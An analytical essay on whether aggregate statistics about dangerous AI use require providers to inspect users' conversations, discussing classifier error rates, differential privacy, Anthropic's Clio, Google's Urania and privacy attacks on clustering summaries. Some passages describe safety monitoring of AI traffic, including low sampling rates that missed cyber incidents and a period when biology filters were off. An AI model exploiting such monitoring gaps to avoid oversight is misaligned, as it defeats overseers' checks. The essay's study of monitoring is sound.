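# Content inspection by AI providers as a precondition of aggregate risk telemetry

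## What has to happen before dangerous AI use can be counted

Companies that run AI models sometimes publish totals about how people use them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users that October, so the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* puts these groups at 1.2 million and 560,000 people. These totals show how large the problem is without identifying any user.

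Some people want regular counts of dangerous AI use, such as how many interactions each month sought help with a pathogen or with breaking into a network. Such totals or rates, released without the individual records, are aggregate risk telemetry. Its advocates offer it as an alternative to per-agent identity, in which each AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) has a persistent identifier that lets someone trace actions to the agent and to whoever is responsible for it. Monthly totals avoid attaching an identifier to everything an agent does, including harmless tasks. They can also be enough for some decisions. A government deciding whether to pay for tighter screening of DNA orders mostly needs to know whether requests about pathogens are rising, which it can learn without knowing who made them. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) lists both unique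 agent IDs, for attribution, and privacy-preserving statistics on model use, for deciding where society should invest in its defences. Replacing IDs with totals assumes that totals provide most of the benefit with much less loss of privacy. Whether that is true depends on how the totals are produced.

OpenAI only sketched its method. It wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing conversations that show signs of each condition, reviewed its definitions with outside experts, and measured how often such conversations occur among real users. It also reported that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking and 0.01% contained signs of psychosis or mania. It did not say how many messages it had examined, or whether people checked any of them. At the least, software had to go through what users had written, because no one can get such figures from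 billing records or log-in times. This is content inspection, which means examining what an interaction says, by software or by a person, for a purpose other than answering it.

Rarity makes the job harder. Take OpenAI's own estimate that one message in 10,000 shows signs of psychosis or mania, and suppose that a classifier (software that assigns an interaction to a category) catches 90% of those and wrongly marks 0.1% of everything else. The two error rates are invented, but they are not pessimistic. A million messages then contain 100 real cases, of which the classifier marks 90, along with about 1,000 messages that have nothing wrong with them. The raw count comes out eleven times too high. There is a standard correction. If $q$ is the share marked, $a$ the detection rate and $b$ the false-alarm rate, the true share is

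$$p = \frac{q-b}{a-b}$$

The corrected estimate depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, $b$. If the real rate is 0.11% and the analyst believes it is 0.10%, the corrected estimate roughly doubles. OpenAI makes a similar point in a footnote, comparing the problem to testing for rare diseases, and warns that its estimates may change materially.

Someone has to measure the error rates, and the obvious way is to have a person or a stronger model judge a sample of real conversations, which means reading more of them. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) recommends roughly the alternative of using invented conversations, so that no one at the company has to review users' conversations routinely. It also cautions that a detector's calibration, the match between its scores and real frequencies, may not carry over from test data to live traffic, which is most of the difficulty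 for a category as rare as one in 10,000.

### What providers publish about weapons and hacking

Much less has been published about dangerous capabilities than about mental health. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, reports on its transparency page that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. The earlier half-yearly totals were 1.1 million for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), 690,000 for the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and 1.45 million for the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). There is no way to tell whether the latest eightfold jump reflects more dangerous use, because the bans cover any breach of the company's terms, including use from a country where Anthropic does not offer its service, and the page does not list bans for weapons or hacking separately.

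In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the American clearinghouse for child sexual abuse material. Of these, 12,614 came from hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with a list of known images, and 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for new ones. Hash matching is among the shallowest forms of content inspection, since the software checks only whether a file is on the list. It works because someone has already catalogued the images. Nobody has a catalogue of every way to ask about culturing a pathogen, so counting those requests requires a classifier.

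Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas that include cyber operations and biological misuse. Five of the case studies concern biology, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. These five don't show how many attempts there were, because the company picked cases that were notable and new, and told readers that they "aren't typical misuse", as WDBO reported. An Anthropic study of 832 accounts that it banned between March 2025 and March 2026 comes somewhat closer to a statistic. Of these accounts, 560 had used AI to write malware and 54 to move between machines inside a network they had already broken into, according to a summary by goargulaainews.web.app (2026). The study covers only accounts that Anthropic had caught and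 chosen to study, so it doesn't give a rate for traffic as a whole.

OpenAI's documents have similar gaps. The company monitors traffic to its developer interface for suspicious cyber activity and may limit a customer's access during a review. It expects this to affect "only a small portion of traffic" but gives no number. In the system card for GPT-5.5 (the safety document released with the model), OpenAI estimated rates of disallowed content on user traffic stripped of identifying details. These estimates are much closer to telemetry. Other percentages in such cards measure something different. For example, OpenAI (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on mental-health conversations deliberately built to be ones that earlier models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

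Even a regular count of flags, which mark interactions that a classifier judges may belong to a dangerous category, would be hard to interpret without knowing how the classifier defines that category. Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model with a classifier that blocked almost every biology question and passed it to a less capable model, which is called a fallback. In August 2026 the company changed the classifier to let ordinary health and classroom questions through. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in testing. If Anthropic had been publishing a monthly total of fallbacks, it would have dropped sharply that month even if users were asking the same questions as before. Providers would therefore need to publish the definition along with the count, and outsiders who want to check the definition will want to see examples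 of what it caught.

### From a prompt to a total

The steps are the same for every category of use. A user's prompt travels to the provider, the company that runs the model, over a connection encrypted against eavesdroppers. The provider's servers then decrypt the prompt, because in an ordinary deployment the model computes on plaintext, or readable text. Some designs move this computation into a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose contents should stay hidden even from the machine's operator. After the model writes its answer, a classifier examines the prompt, the answer or both, either before the user sees anything or some time later. In a May 2025 document, Anthropic described doing both, with real-time classifiers that block dangerous uses and more powerful offline ones that look for attempts to get around the safeguards. The classifier attaches a label,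 a program counts the labels, and the provider releases the total.

In symbols, let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the interactions in a month, and let $f(x)$ equal 1 if interaction $x$ falls in the category and 0 if it does not. The total is

$$S = f(x_1) + f(x_2) + \dots + f(x_n)$$

The sum $S$ is a single number and reveals very little. But computing it requires evaluating $f$ on every record, and someone or something must have access to $x_7$ to evaluate $f(x_7)$. The privacy question is therefore who does the evaluating and what they keep afterwards. By default the provider does it, since it already has the plaintext.

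A count of people takes more than this. OpenAI's 0.15% is a share of users, and a user who sends forty alarming messages counts once. The calculation has to group messages by account, ask whether any of an account's messages deserves a flag, and only then add up:

$$S_{\text{users}} = \sum_{u} \max_{i \in u} f(x_i)$$

Here $i \in u$ runs over the messages of user $u$. While messages are being grouped by user, a table linking accounts to flags exists somewhere, even if only a percentage is published.

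The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes an unusually complete example of the whole process, taken from Anthropic's risk report of August 2026. For eleven months, the company's biology classifiers had not run on conversations between its models and roughly 50,000 contractors, whom outside vendors hire to rate and test the models. To find out whether anyone had exploited the gap, Anthropic had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, check every human turn in about 133 million exchanges for harmful biology. Sonnet flagged 1,197 transcripts. Of those, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and deliberate safety testing explained all but 62 of the others. Staff read the 62, plus 30 of the test transcripts picked at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

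The final figure is close to zero, and reaching it required software to scan everything the contractors had typed and people to read 92 transcripts. These conversations came from contractors, not customers, but counting dangerous use in customer traffic would require the same two steps.

### Two kinds of privacy

In a 2020 paper on what they call structured transparency, Andrew Trask and colleagues distinguish input privacy from output privacy. Input privacy protects individual records from whoever computes the result. Output privacy prevents anyone who reads the result from working backwards to a person. The two are independent, so a provider that reads every conversation and publishes one coarsely rounded percentage offers strong output privacy but no input privacy.

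Much of the reassuring vocabulary around statistics concerns the output side, and this includes its most rigorous tool, differential privacy. Let $M$ be a randomised procedure that turns a dataset into a published result. $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ only in one person's data, and any set $O$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[M(D') \in O]$$

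With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 1.11, so adding or removing someone's entire history can make any result at most about 11% more likely. Someone who sees the result can therefore infer very little about whether that person was in the data. The usual way to achieve this for a count is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale $\Delta/\varepsilon$, where $\Delta$ is the most that one person can change the total.

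If each person counts at most once, $\Delta$ is 1, and at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the noise has a standard deviation of about 14 people. That is negligible in a count of 1.2 million people, but if the true count of people seeking help with a biological weapon is six, the published figure could easily be 20, or negative. The guarantee therefore makes counts least reliable for the rare problems that worry weapons experts most. A provider can reduce the noise by raising $\varepsilon$, which weakens the guarantee, or it can publish counts that cover longer periods. If the count is of interactions instead of people, one busy user could shift it by thousands, so the provider has to cap each account's contribution, which again means keeping track of accounts.

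None of this addresses input privacy, because the definition covers what leaves $M$ but not who runs $M$. In the usual "central" version, a trusted party holds all the raw data, computes the true total and adds the noise at the end. In the "local" version, each person scrambles their own data before handing it over. This works for a yes-or-no survey question but not for a prompt, because a user who scrambles their prompt gets a useless answer.

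### Counting with less reading

The provider may be able to avoid inspecting everything, most simply by taking a random sample. If it classifies $m$ interactions out of $n$ and multiplies the number of flags by $n/m$, it gets an unbiased estimate of how many the classifier would have flagged in all $n$, and most users' conversations go unexamined. This works very well for common categories. At a prevalence of one in 10,000, a sample of a million messages yields about 100 cases, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%. At one in ten million, the same precision requires a billion messages, a thousand times as many.

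Anthropic's monitoring of its own internal traffic shows how sampling can miss rare events. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's account of the company's report, Anthropic monitors some kinds of agent traffic in full, others at 25% or 5%, and some at only 0.2% or 0.02%. The cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating all occurred in traffic sampled at 0.2%. At that rate, an event that leaves traces in ten transcripts has about a 2% chance of appearing in the sample. Sampling also does not make inspection any less intrusive for the people whose traffic is selected, and they do not know that it was.

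Using only metadata would avoid inspecting content altogether. A provider knows who pays for an account, where it connects from and how much computing it uses. Goemans and colleagues think a cloud company could in principle detect misuse from computing use when a task is both prone to misuse and computationally intensive, such as searching code for vulnerabilities. But they doubt that such use will stand out for long among other customers' heavy workloads. Even if it does, an attacker and a company testing its own software would produce the same pattern, so it cannot supply the $f$ in the formula. Under their proposal, a compute spike combined with a classifier's signal would justify inspecting the raw logs, so metadata would help determine whose content is inspected.

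Surveys, which don't depend on the provider, measure ordinary use reasonably well. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, cite one from October 2025 in which 35% of American adults aged 18 to 49 said they used AI tools at least weekly for mental health support. But no one planning an attack will disclose it in a survey. Victims and journalists report some harms after the fact, and Mengesha and colleagues tried to build trends from databases of these reports. They concluded that the data on cyberattacks and deepfake scams could not support any classification, partly because attackers don't disclose what they do and failed attacks go unreported. Such reports are even less useful for biological weapons, because the purpose of counting requests is to learn something before there is a victim.

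Their most successful case was chatbots and self-harm. They estimated that American users had about 4 million conversations seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, and that the chatbot encouraged the user, or failed to discourage them, in about 2.4 million of these in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The estimates come from public sources, but they still depend on a provider's content inspection. One source is OpenAI's 0.15% figure, which the researchers extended to every other chatbot, and another is OpenAI's grading of its own models' responses.

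User reports to the provider have a different weakness. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes them as one of two channels, alongside the company's own detection systems. People who see a threatening post on a social network can report it, but in a private exchange with an AI model, the only human present is usually the one asking, so no one else is there to report a request for help with a weapon.

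Akpinar and colleagues at Microsoft classify only what the AI wrote. Their detectors look for eight behaviours that may contribute to psychological harm, such as claiming to have emotions or presenting the model as better than human company. Their best system uses a classifier that needs little compute to pick out likely cases, which a language model then confirms. On held-out test data, about 86% of its flags were correct, and it found about 76% of the cases present. Classifying only responses reduces what the provider has to examine, and it suits a study of how the model behaves. It is less suited to counting dangerous requests. Instructions for making a toxin reveal what the user asked for, so reading the answer is still content inspection. When the model refuses, the answer may show little about the request, so the total would miss many of the requests that were refused. The total also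 depends on which detector is used. On 10,066 responses from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, the share flagged ranged from 0.4% to 3.8% across their systems.

The last candidate is a probe, a small classifier that works from a model's internal activations instead of the text. Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes a prompt, and a probe can learn to recognise from them that the topic is, say, a pathogen. Akpinar and colleagues mention probes but build their detectors without them, because they want a method that works on models whose internals are inaccessible. For a provider with access to its own model, a probe takes little compute and needs no second copy of the conversation. But the activations exist only because the model has processed the plaintext, and the probe's output is a judgment about what the user said, so the probe still evaluates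 $f$. Of all these substitutes, only metadata, surveys and victims' reports avoid fresh inspection, and none of those three can count dangerous requests.

### Whether the model's own processing makes the question moot

The objection that a classifier adds nothing new, because the model must already process every prompt to respond, is partly right. The plaintext is on the provider's machines whether or not anyone counts anything, and where a provider already runs a classifier to block dangerous answers, tallying its flags is a small further step.

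But the software answers users at their request, and it classifies their conversations for someone else. The resulting label can have consequences the user did not ask for, such as a switch to a weaker model, a suspension of access, or an employee opening the transcript. The label can also be kept after the conversation ends. Users who accept that software must process their words to answer them have not thereby agreed to have those words classified or the result recorded.

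Anthropic's contractor episode shows that processing content is separate from inspecting it. The setting that turned off blocking had also turned off the logging of flags. Over eleven months the company's models processed some 133 million exchanges, and at the end Anthropic did not know how many concerned biological weapons. It found out by having a second model review the transcripts.

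## The view that aggregation protects users

Most defenders of aggregate statistics accept that software must process conversations to produce them. They think this harms users very little, as long as no employee reads the conversations and nothing in the result identifies a person. Anthropic has made the fullest case for this view, based on Clio, a system it built to study how people use Claude. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) start from the fact that there is "remarkably little public data" about real use, although the providers hold the records that would supply it.

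"Clio: Privacy-Preserving Insights into Real-World AI Use" gives four reasons why providers have kept their usage data to themselves. People tell AI models sensitive things about their lives and businesses. Reviewing conversations would be repetitive and sometimes distressing for employees. Competitors could learn from whatever a company published. And millions of messages arrive every day, far more than any team could read. Clio is meant to address all of these except competition. A model reads the conversations and people see only broad categories, much as Google Trends shows what the public searches for without showing who searched.

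The need for such data is the strongest part of the case. Before a release, testers can look only for the kinds of misuse they have thought of, so some kinds will become visible only in real use. Merlin Stein, Jamie Bernardi and Connor Dunlop made a related argument to governments in a 2024 paper on monitoring AI after its release. They propose that governments collect data on how people use models and the applications built on them, and connect it with data on incidents and wider effects, borrowing from information-sharing arrangements in other industries. With both kinds of data, governments can better tell whether a rise in reported AI-assisted fraud means that the tools have become more dangerous or only that more people use them.

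Users may also gain from this kind of inspection. Anthropic's safety classifiers had been flagging job seekers who wanted help with their CVs, programmers with questions about network security, and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing how much damage a sword does. Clio grouped the flagged conversations by topic, so staff could spot harmless groups and adjust the classifiers to stop flagging them. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), a blog post that accompanied the paper, presents the system as evidence that safety and privacy "aren't mutually exclusive".

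### How Clio turns conversations into categories

Clio takes a random sample of conversations and extracts several "facets" from each, which are attributes such as the language, the number of turns or the task the user wanted done. A simple program can count turns, but a language model has to read the conversation to describe the task. In an example Tamkin and colleagues take from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, a user wants a caption for a video about why local businesses should use video marketing. The model summarizes the request in one sentence.

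A second model converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Clio then groups the embeddings with a standard algorithm called k-means. If $e_1, \dots, e_n$ are the embeddings, the algorithm looks for $k$ centres $c_1, \dots, c_k$ that make this sum as small as it can:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{j} \lVert e_i - c_j \rVert^2$$

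K-means assigns every embedding to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of the embeddings assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the results barely change. Anthropic chooses the number of centres, $k$, to suit the size of the sample, and $k$ can be in the thousands.

Next, a larger model reads some of the summaries in each cluster and writes a title and a short description. Clio then groups the clusters into broader ones, so the video caption ends up under captions for social media, then social media content, and finally digital marketing. Analysts browse the result as a map or a tree, and can colour it by another facet to see, for instance, which topics come up unusually often in Japanese.

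Anthropic built privacy protections into four points of this process. The model that summarises a conversation has instructions to leave out private information. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. The model that describes each cluster has the same instruction to leave out private information. Another model audits the descriptions and removes any cluster that still contains private information.

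The first model therefore sees the full plaintext of every conversation in the sample, and the later ones work mostly from summaries. The raw conversations stay in a restricted environment that only a few authorised staff can enter, and everyone else at Anthropic sees only clusters. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run over 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, of which $45.00 pays for the model that reads the conversations. At that rate, a million would cost less than $500, so money no longer limits how much a provider can inspect.

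### What the tests measured

To test the accuracy of Clio's categories, the researchers had Claude write 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio formed its own clusters and matched them to the 20 topics, placing 94% of the conversations correctly, against 5% for random guessing. On a second set of 19,488 conversations about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs, accuracy fell to 84%. The researchers attributed this partly to Claude's reluctance to engage with such material, which affected both the test conversations and the summaries, and partly to overlap between the 18 categories. The 84% figure is more relevant to counting dangerous use, but it probably still overstates Clio's accuracy for that purpose. Each topic in these tests made up about 5% of the data on average, so the results show little about categories as rare as one message in 10,000,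 where false alarms far outnumber real cases.

For the privacy test, a model scored text from 5,000 real conversations on a scale from 1 (could identify an individual) to 5 (identifies no one). A score of 3, for text that might narrow the author down to a few thousand people, counted as acceptable. About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2. That share fell to about 1.5% after the summarising step, and once Clio had produced its cluster descriptions, nothing scored below 4. The scoring model matched the known answer on 98% of 1,237 test examples.

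Clio can run from day to day without human readers, but Anthropic staff read some conversations to check its summaries. They compared 200 summaries with the original conversations and judged 96% accurate. Safety systems had flagged half of these conversations, and the other half were a random selection from ordinary users.

None of this is a formal guarantee. Differential privacy requires a proof that one person's data can change the result only by a limited amount, whatever the dataset. This is hard to prove for Clio because its models write detailed descriptions from summaries of users' conversations. An older standard, k-anonymity, requires each published record to look the same as at least $k-1$ others, which makes sense for a table with fixed columns but not for a paragraph. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge both difficulties. They combine several imperfect protections and test whether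 they work.

### What changes when Anthropic uses Clio for safety

Anthropic also uses Clio to find people who break its rules, and it removes some of the protections when it does. Tamkin and colleagues explain that these safety runs skip the minimum cluster sizes and the final audit so that Anthropic can identify the accounts responsible and act against them. Only a small number of authorised people can access the results, and designated members of the Trust and Safety team may read conversations flagged for breaking the usage policy. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, a help page for customers, says that employees have no access to raw conversations when Clio is used for research, but mentions "a different version of Clio" for safety.

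This version has caught things that checks on single conversations would miss. In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts were working together to produce spam, and Anthropic removed them. Before the 2024 American elections, Anthropic had Claude pick out conversations about US politics, voting or democratic participation, and ran Clio on those. Some of the clusters were innocent, such as explanations of how the political system works. Others led Anthropic to run Clio again, do some manual review and remove accounts, mostly for writing ordinary campaign material, which its rules forbid. Anthropic did not ban anyone automatically based on a cluster.

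Regular counts of dangerous use would resemble this safety version more than the research version. Suppose that six accounts in a month seek serious help with a pathogen. Under the research rules, Clio would discard a cluster that small, and the public total would omit the cases it was supposed to count. If the provider drops the minimum cluster size to keep them, it has a short list of suspicious accounts, and publishing the total without looking at who they were would be strange, even irresponsible. A provider could plausibly keep statistics on common misuse, such as phishing emails, separate from enforcement and apply all four protections to them, but counts of the rarest and most dangerous misuse will usually come from investigating individuals.

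Tamkin and colleagues write that Clio is "not useful for identifying rare (but possibly very consequential) patterns", such as a single case of extreme misuse.

Its clusters are also a poor basis for counting. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns outside researchers against using them for strong claims about how common different harms are. The prompts that name clusters favour clear descriptions of harmful behaviour, so a label can sound worse than the typical conversation in its cluster, and two runs on the same data produce different clusters. Anthropic recommends classifiers with fixed categories for measuring how often something happens.

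The total would omit some customers. The published research covers only individual users, and even the safety runs leave out certain accounts, including trusted organisations whose contracts specify zero data retention, meaning the provider does not store prompts and responses after answering.

### OpenAI's fixed categories

*How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a working paper by OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard, already uses fixed categories. OpenAI's announcement, *How people are using ChatGPT*, puts the sample at 1.5 million conversations, while *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a news summary, describes 1.58 million messages from more than 1.1 million conversations. Either way, the study could show large changes in behaviour. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from about 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later, according to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How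 People Use ChatGPT* (2025).

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes how OpenAI produced such figures. An internal tool called Privacy Filter first processed the raw messages to remove personal details. Five language-model classifiers, each with up to 333 labels, then sorted the remaining text, and OpenAI published only results that covered at least 100 users. eDiscovery Today notes that the classifiers could also use up to ten earlier messages as context. OpenAI states that its researchers did not read messages, but the classifiers still processed what people asked, since sorting a message requires that content and removing identifying details leaves it in place.

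Fixed labels protect users better than free text in one respect, because a label such as "health advice" cannot repeat anything a user wrote. But they find only what someone has already defined, while Clio can find misuse that nobody anticipated. A provider that wants both advantages will probably use both methods, and its software will process some conversations twice.

An earlier OpenAI study shows how research on groups can require detailed records about individuals. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), the researchers ran classifiers over all the conversations of the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode, along with a random sample from other users. They used a user identifier to match the heavy users' survey answers to the classifier results. No person reviewed the conversations, but the researchers had to assemble a record for each heavy user,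 combining survey answers with labels for what that user had discussed, to find a correlation across the group.

### Google's mathematical guarantee

Researchers at Google designed *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) to give a system like Clio the guarantee that Clio lacks. Like Clio, it uses a language model to summarise each conversation and then computes an embedding of the summary. After that, information about any one conversation can reach the output only through a noisy calculation.

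Urania groups conversations using a version of k-means that adds noise when it computes the cluster centres. It also adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips any cluster whose noisy size falls below a threshold. For each remaining cluster, a language model reads a sample of the conversations and picks up to five keywords for each conversation from a list prepared in advance. Urania counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most frequent. A model then describes the cluster using only those keywords.

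The guarantee is slightly looser than the pure form of differential privacy, because it adds a small term $\delta$ to the right-hand side of the inequality that defines it. Three steps spend the privacy budget, namely the centres, the cluster sizes and the keyword counts. Budgets for successive steps add up, so the whole system satisfies the inequality with

$$\varepsilon = \varepsilon_{\text{centres}} + \varepsilon_{\text{sizes}} + \varepsilon_{\text{keywords}}$$

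The last step does not weaken privacy, because the model that writes the descriptions receives only data that is already protected, and further processing cannot undo that protection. Unlike Clio's safeguards, this protection would hold even if a language model failed to follow its instructions and chose a revealing keyword.

The two datasets that the inequality compares here differ by a single conversation, so the guarantee applies to each conversation separately, and many people have dozens. If someone has 20 conversations in the sample and $\varepsilon$ is 1, the factor that limits what the output can reveal about all 20 together is $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, which is effectively no protection. Capping each account's contribution, as with counts of interactions, solves this problem.

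*A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (2025), by Knop and Liu, describes how Google compared Urania with a simplified imitation of Clio, using an attack designed to detect whether a particular sensitive conversation was in the data. The attack scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the imitation, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Urania did better, but the test was weak because the attack barely beat guessing even against the unprotected system. Stricter privacy settings also produced fewer and vaguer clusters. Even so, in one evaluation, language models rated Urania's cluster descriptions better than the imitation's up to 70% of the time, perhaps because common keywords make for tidier summaries.

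Google has since used Urania on real traffic. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) applies it to conversations in which people asked Google's Nano Banana model to create or edit images, and describes the result as "end-to-end privacy protection". Here the phrase means that the guarantee covers the whole calculation, from the set of conversations to the published descriptions. Readers may confuse this with end-to-end encryption, which prevents the company carrying a message from reading it, whereas Google's software reads the plaintext at the start of Urania's calculation. Liu and colleagues state that the guarantee covers only the output. A separate Google project instead moves this kind of analysis into sealed hardware.

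Later work treats Urania as a private version of Clio, and *SHIP* (2026) compares five methods that offer the same kind of strict guarantee. The goal of all this research is to produce more useful descriptions for a given level of output privacy.

### How private details can end up in a summary

Without a formal guarantee, the safety of a published summary depends on how the provider writes it. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) tested how much such summaries can leak. Mehta generated 3,000 artificial conversations on 24 topics and, with a probability of 60%, planted "canaries" in them, which were easily recognised inventions such as email addresses, phone numbers, street addresses and distinctive phrases. The conversations formed 54 clusters, 52 of which contained canaries. When the summaries quoted example conversations, canaries appeared in 50 of the 52, a leak rate of 96%. Mehta then published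 only clusters with at least 25 conversations and used pattern matching to remove anything that looked like an identifier. The leaks fell to zero, and the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32.

Both results follow largely from the design. A summary that copies from conversations full of email addresses will contain email addresses. The filter that removed them had patterns for these identifiers and for the canaries, so its perfect score is little evidence of how it would handle details that follow no pattern, such as an unusual job in a small town. Mehta also did not test Clio, which tells its models not to quote private information. The benchmark is most useful as a warning to anyone who plans to illustrate risk statistics with examples from real users. Outsiders would want such examples to check a classifier's definitions.

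Annamalai and colleagues did attack Clio, or rather a copy that they built from the published description. They mixed artificial medical conversations with real ones from WildChat and imagined an attacker who knows a person's age, gender and one symptom, and who wants to learn the person's disease. The attacker plants conversations designed to land in the same cluster as the target's and to influence the summary. With Claude models running the system, the attacker named the right disease in 39% of cases, compared with 22% for an educated guess without Clio. A more cautious version of the attack gave an answer in only 17% of cases but was right every time. (The 65% in the paper's abstract comes from a copy that ran on Qwen, a family of open models from China.)

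The attack extracted the disease from 163 cluster summaries across four families of models, and the final audit rejected none of them. The auditing model gave more than half of them its best privacy score, on the grounds that age, gender and common symptoms identify nobody. This undercuts Anthropic's own privacy test, in which a model also did the scoring. The attack was much less successful against Urania. Even with $\varepsilon$ at 25, which is far too high to give a meaningful formal guarantee, the share of the cautious attacker's answers that were correct fell from 100% to between 15% and 51%, depending on the model.

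How much this matters in practice depends on sample size. Most of the experiments used 1,000 conversations. With 100,000 conversations and an attacker who knew five symptoms instead of one, the cautious attack succeeded for 2% of targets when Claude models ran the system. A real study also draws its sample from far more traffic. If the study samples one in every 1,000 conversations (a hypothetical rate) and a cluster needs 50, the attacker has to plant about 49,000 conversations to get 49 into the sample. Even then, the target's conversation has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being sampled.

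### Opening the data to outsiders

Anthropic has since renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights" and begun sharing its results with others. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research*, from August 2026, reports on a pilot with a Stanford laboratory that studies how people work with AI, an Oxford laboratory that studies how they feel while using it, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Each group wrote its own questions, and Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The researchers received only categories and percentages, which Anthropic has also published, and never saw a conversation. Anthropic had no say in their conclusions beyond checks on privacy, security, confidentiality and accuracy. The Stanford group found that in more than half of its sample, people gave Claude work that affected others or was hard to undo.

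The pilot strengthens the case for aggregation because it shows that people with no stake in the company can learn something new from the data without reading anyone's messages. But it also showed that Claude's answers depend heavily on how a researcher words a question, and Anthropic concedes that errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the underlying conversations. The groups practised on WildChat, where they could check the answers, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on real traffic. Anthropic withheld all the results of one of Oxford's questions for this reason. A government that received monthly totals of dangerous use would likewise be unable to tell a real rise from an error caused by a badly worded question without asking someone to read more conversations.

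Some categories concerned prohibited activities. Anthropic sent this aggregated information to its Safeguards team for review, as it does whenever the tool finds violations, and shared most of it with the researchers. It altered or removed only the categories that described how people got around its protections, which made up less than 5% of the conversations in each study.

Before the release, Anthropic gave a group at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify users from the published clusters. The group identified no one. The closest it came was linking one cluster to a popular open-source tool, and Anthropic plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially as a result. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider an attacker who plants conversations in advance, and that working with outside researchers gives more people the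 motive and knowledge to try. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult for the reward, partly because it publishes a sample's dates only after they have passed. Anthropic is probably right about the odds for studies of this size, but as Annamalai and colleagues point out, the protection depends on those odds rather than a proof.

Risk telemetry could avoid most of this dispute by publishing numbers without any descriptions. As Mehta points out, a count cannot contain what a user wrote, but it can still reveal information by subtraction. Anthropic gives the example of 100 conversations sorted by how frustrated the user was, with 70% "low", 29% "medium" and the third figure withheld because it is too small. Anyone can work out that one conversation was "high". Rounding or adding noise prevents this, and for a national monthly total the risk to any individual is tiny.

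So the view is well supported on the point it was meant to address, that careful aggregation gives users output privacy, which limits what outsiders can learn from the published result. Anthropic is explicit about that scope. The threat model it gave the Imperial group, a list of attacks the system should withstand, assumes an outsider who works only from what the company publishes. It leaves out how Anthropic handles user data in general, how it uses the tool internally and how well it secures its own infrastructure.

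## The view that the provider's reading is itself the intrusion

People who object to inspection itself think the intrusion happens as soon as software sorts a user's conversation into "seeks help with a pathogen" or "does not", whether the company then publishes a rounded percentage or nothing at all. Even perfect output privacy would not meet their objection, because it protects users from people who see the published results, not from the provider.

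Several separate arguments lead to that conclusion, and some are much better than others.

### Words given for one purpose

The most influential argument is a philosophical one from Nissenbaum (2004), whose *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* holds that privacy depends on whether information moves according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. If a patient tells a doctor about a drinking problem, for example, the doctor may tell a specialist but not the patient's employer. Nissenbaum (2007) points out that lawyers and doctors have long had such confidentiality rules. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* describes the theory as perhaps the dominant one among policy-oriented scholars in law and computer science.

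The theory describes a flow of information by five features: the type of information, its subject, its sender, its recipient, and the condition on which it passes, such as "in confidence" or "with consent". When a provider classifies a chat, the first three stay the same. The recipient changes a little, because the text also goes to the safety team's systems. The condition changes most, because the user typed the words to get an answer and the provider uses them to judge whether the user is dangerous. Classification also creates a new piece of information, the label, which the user never gave to anyone.

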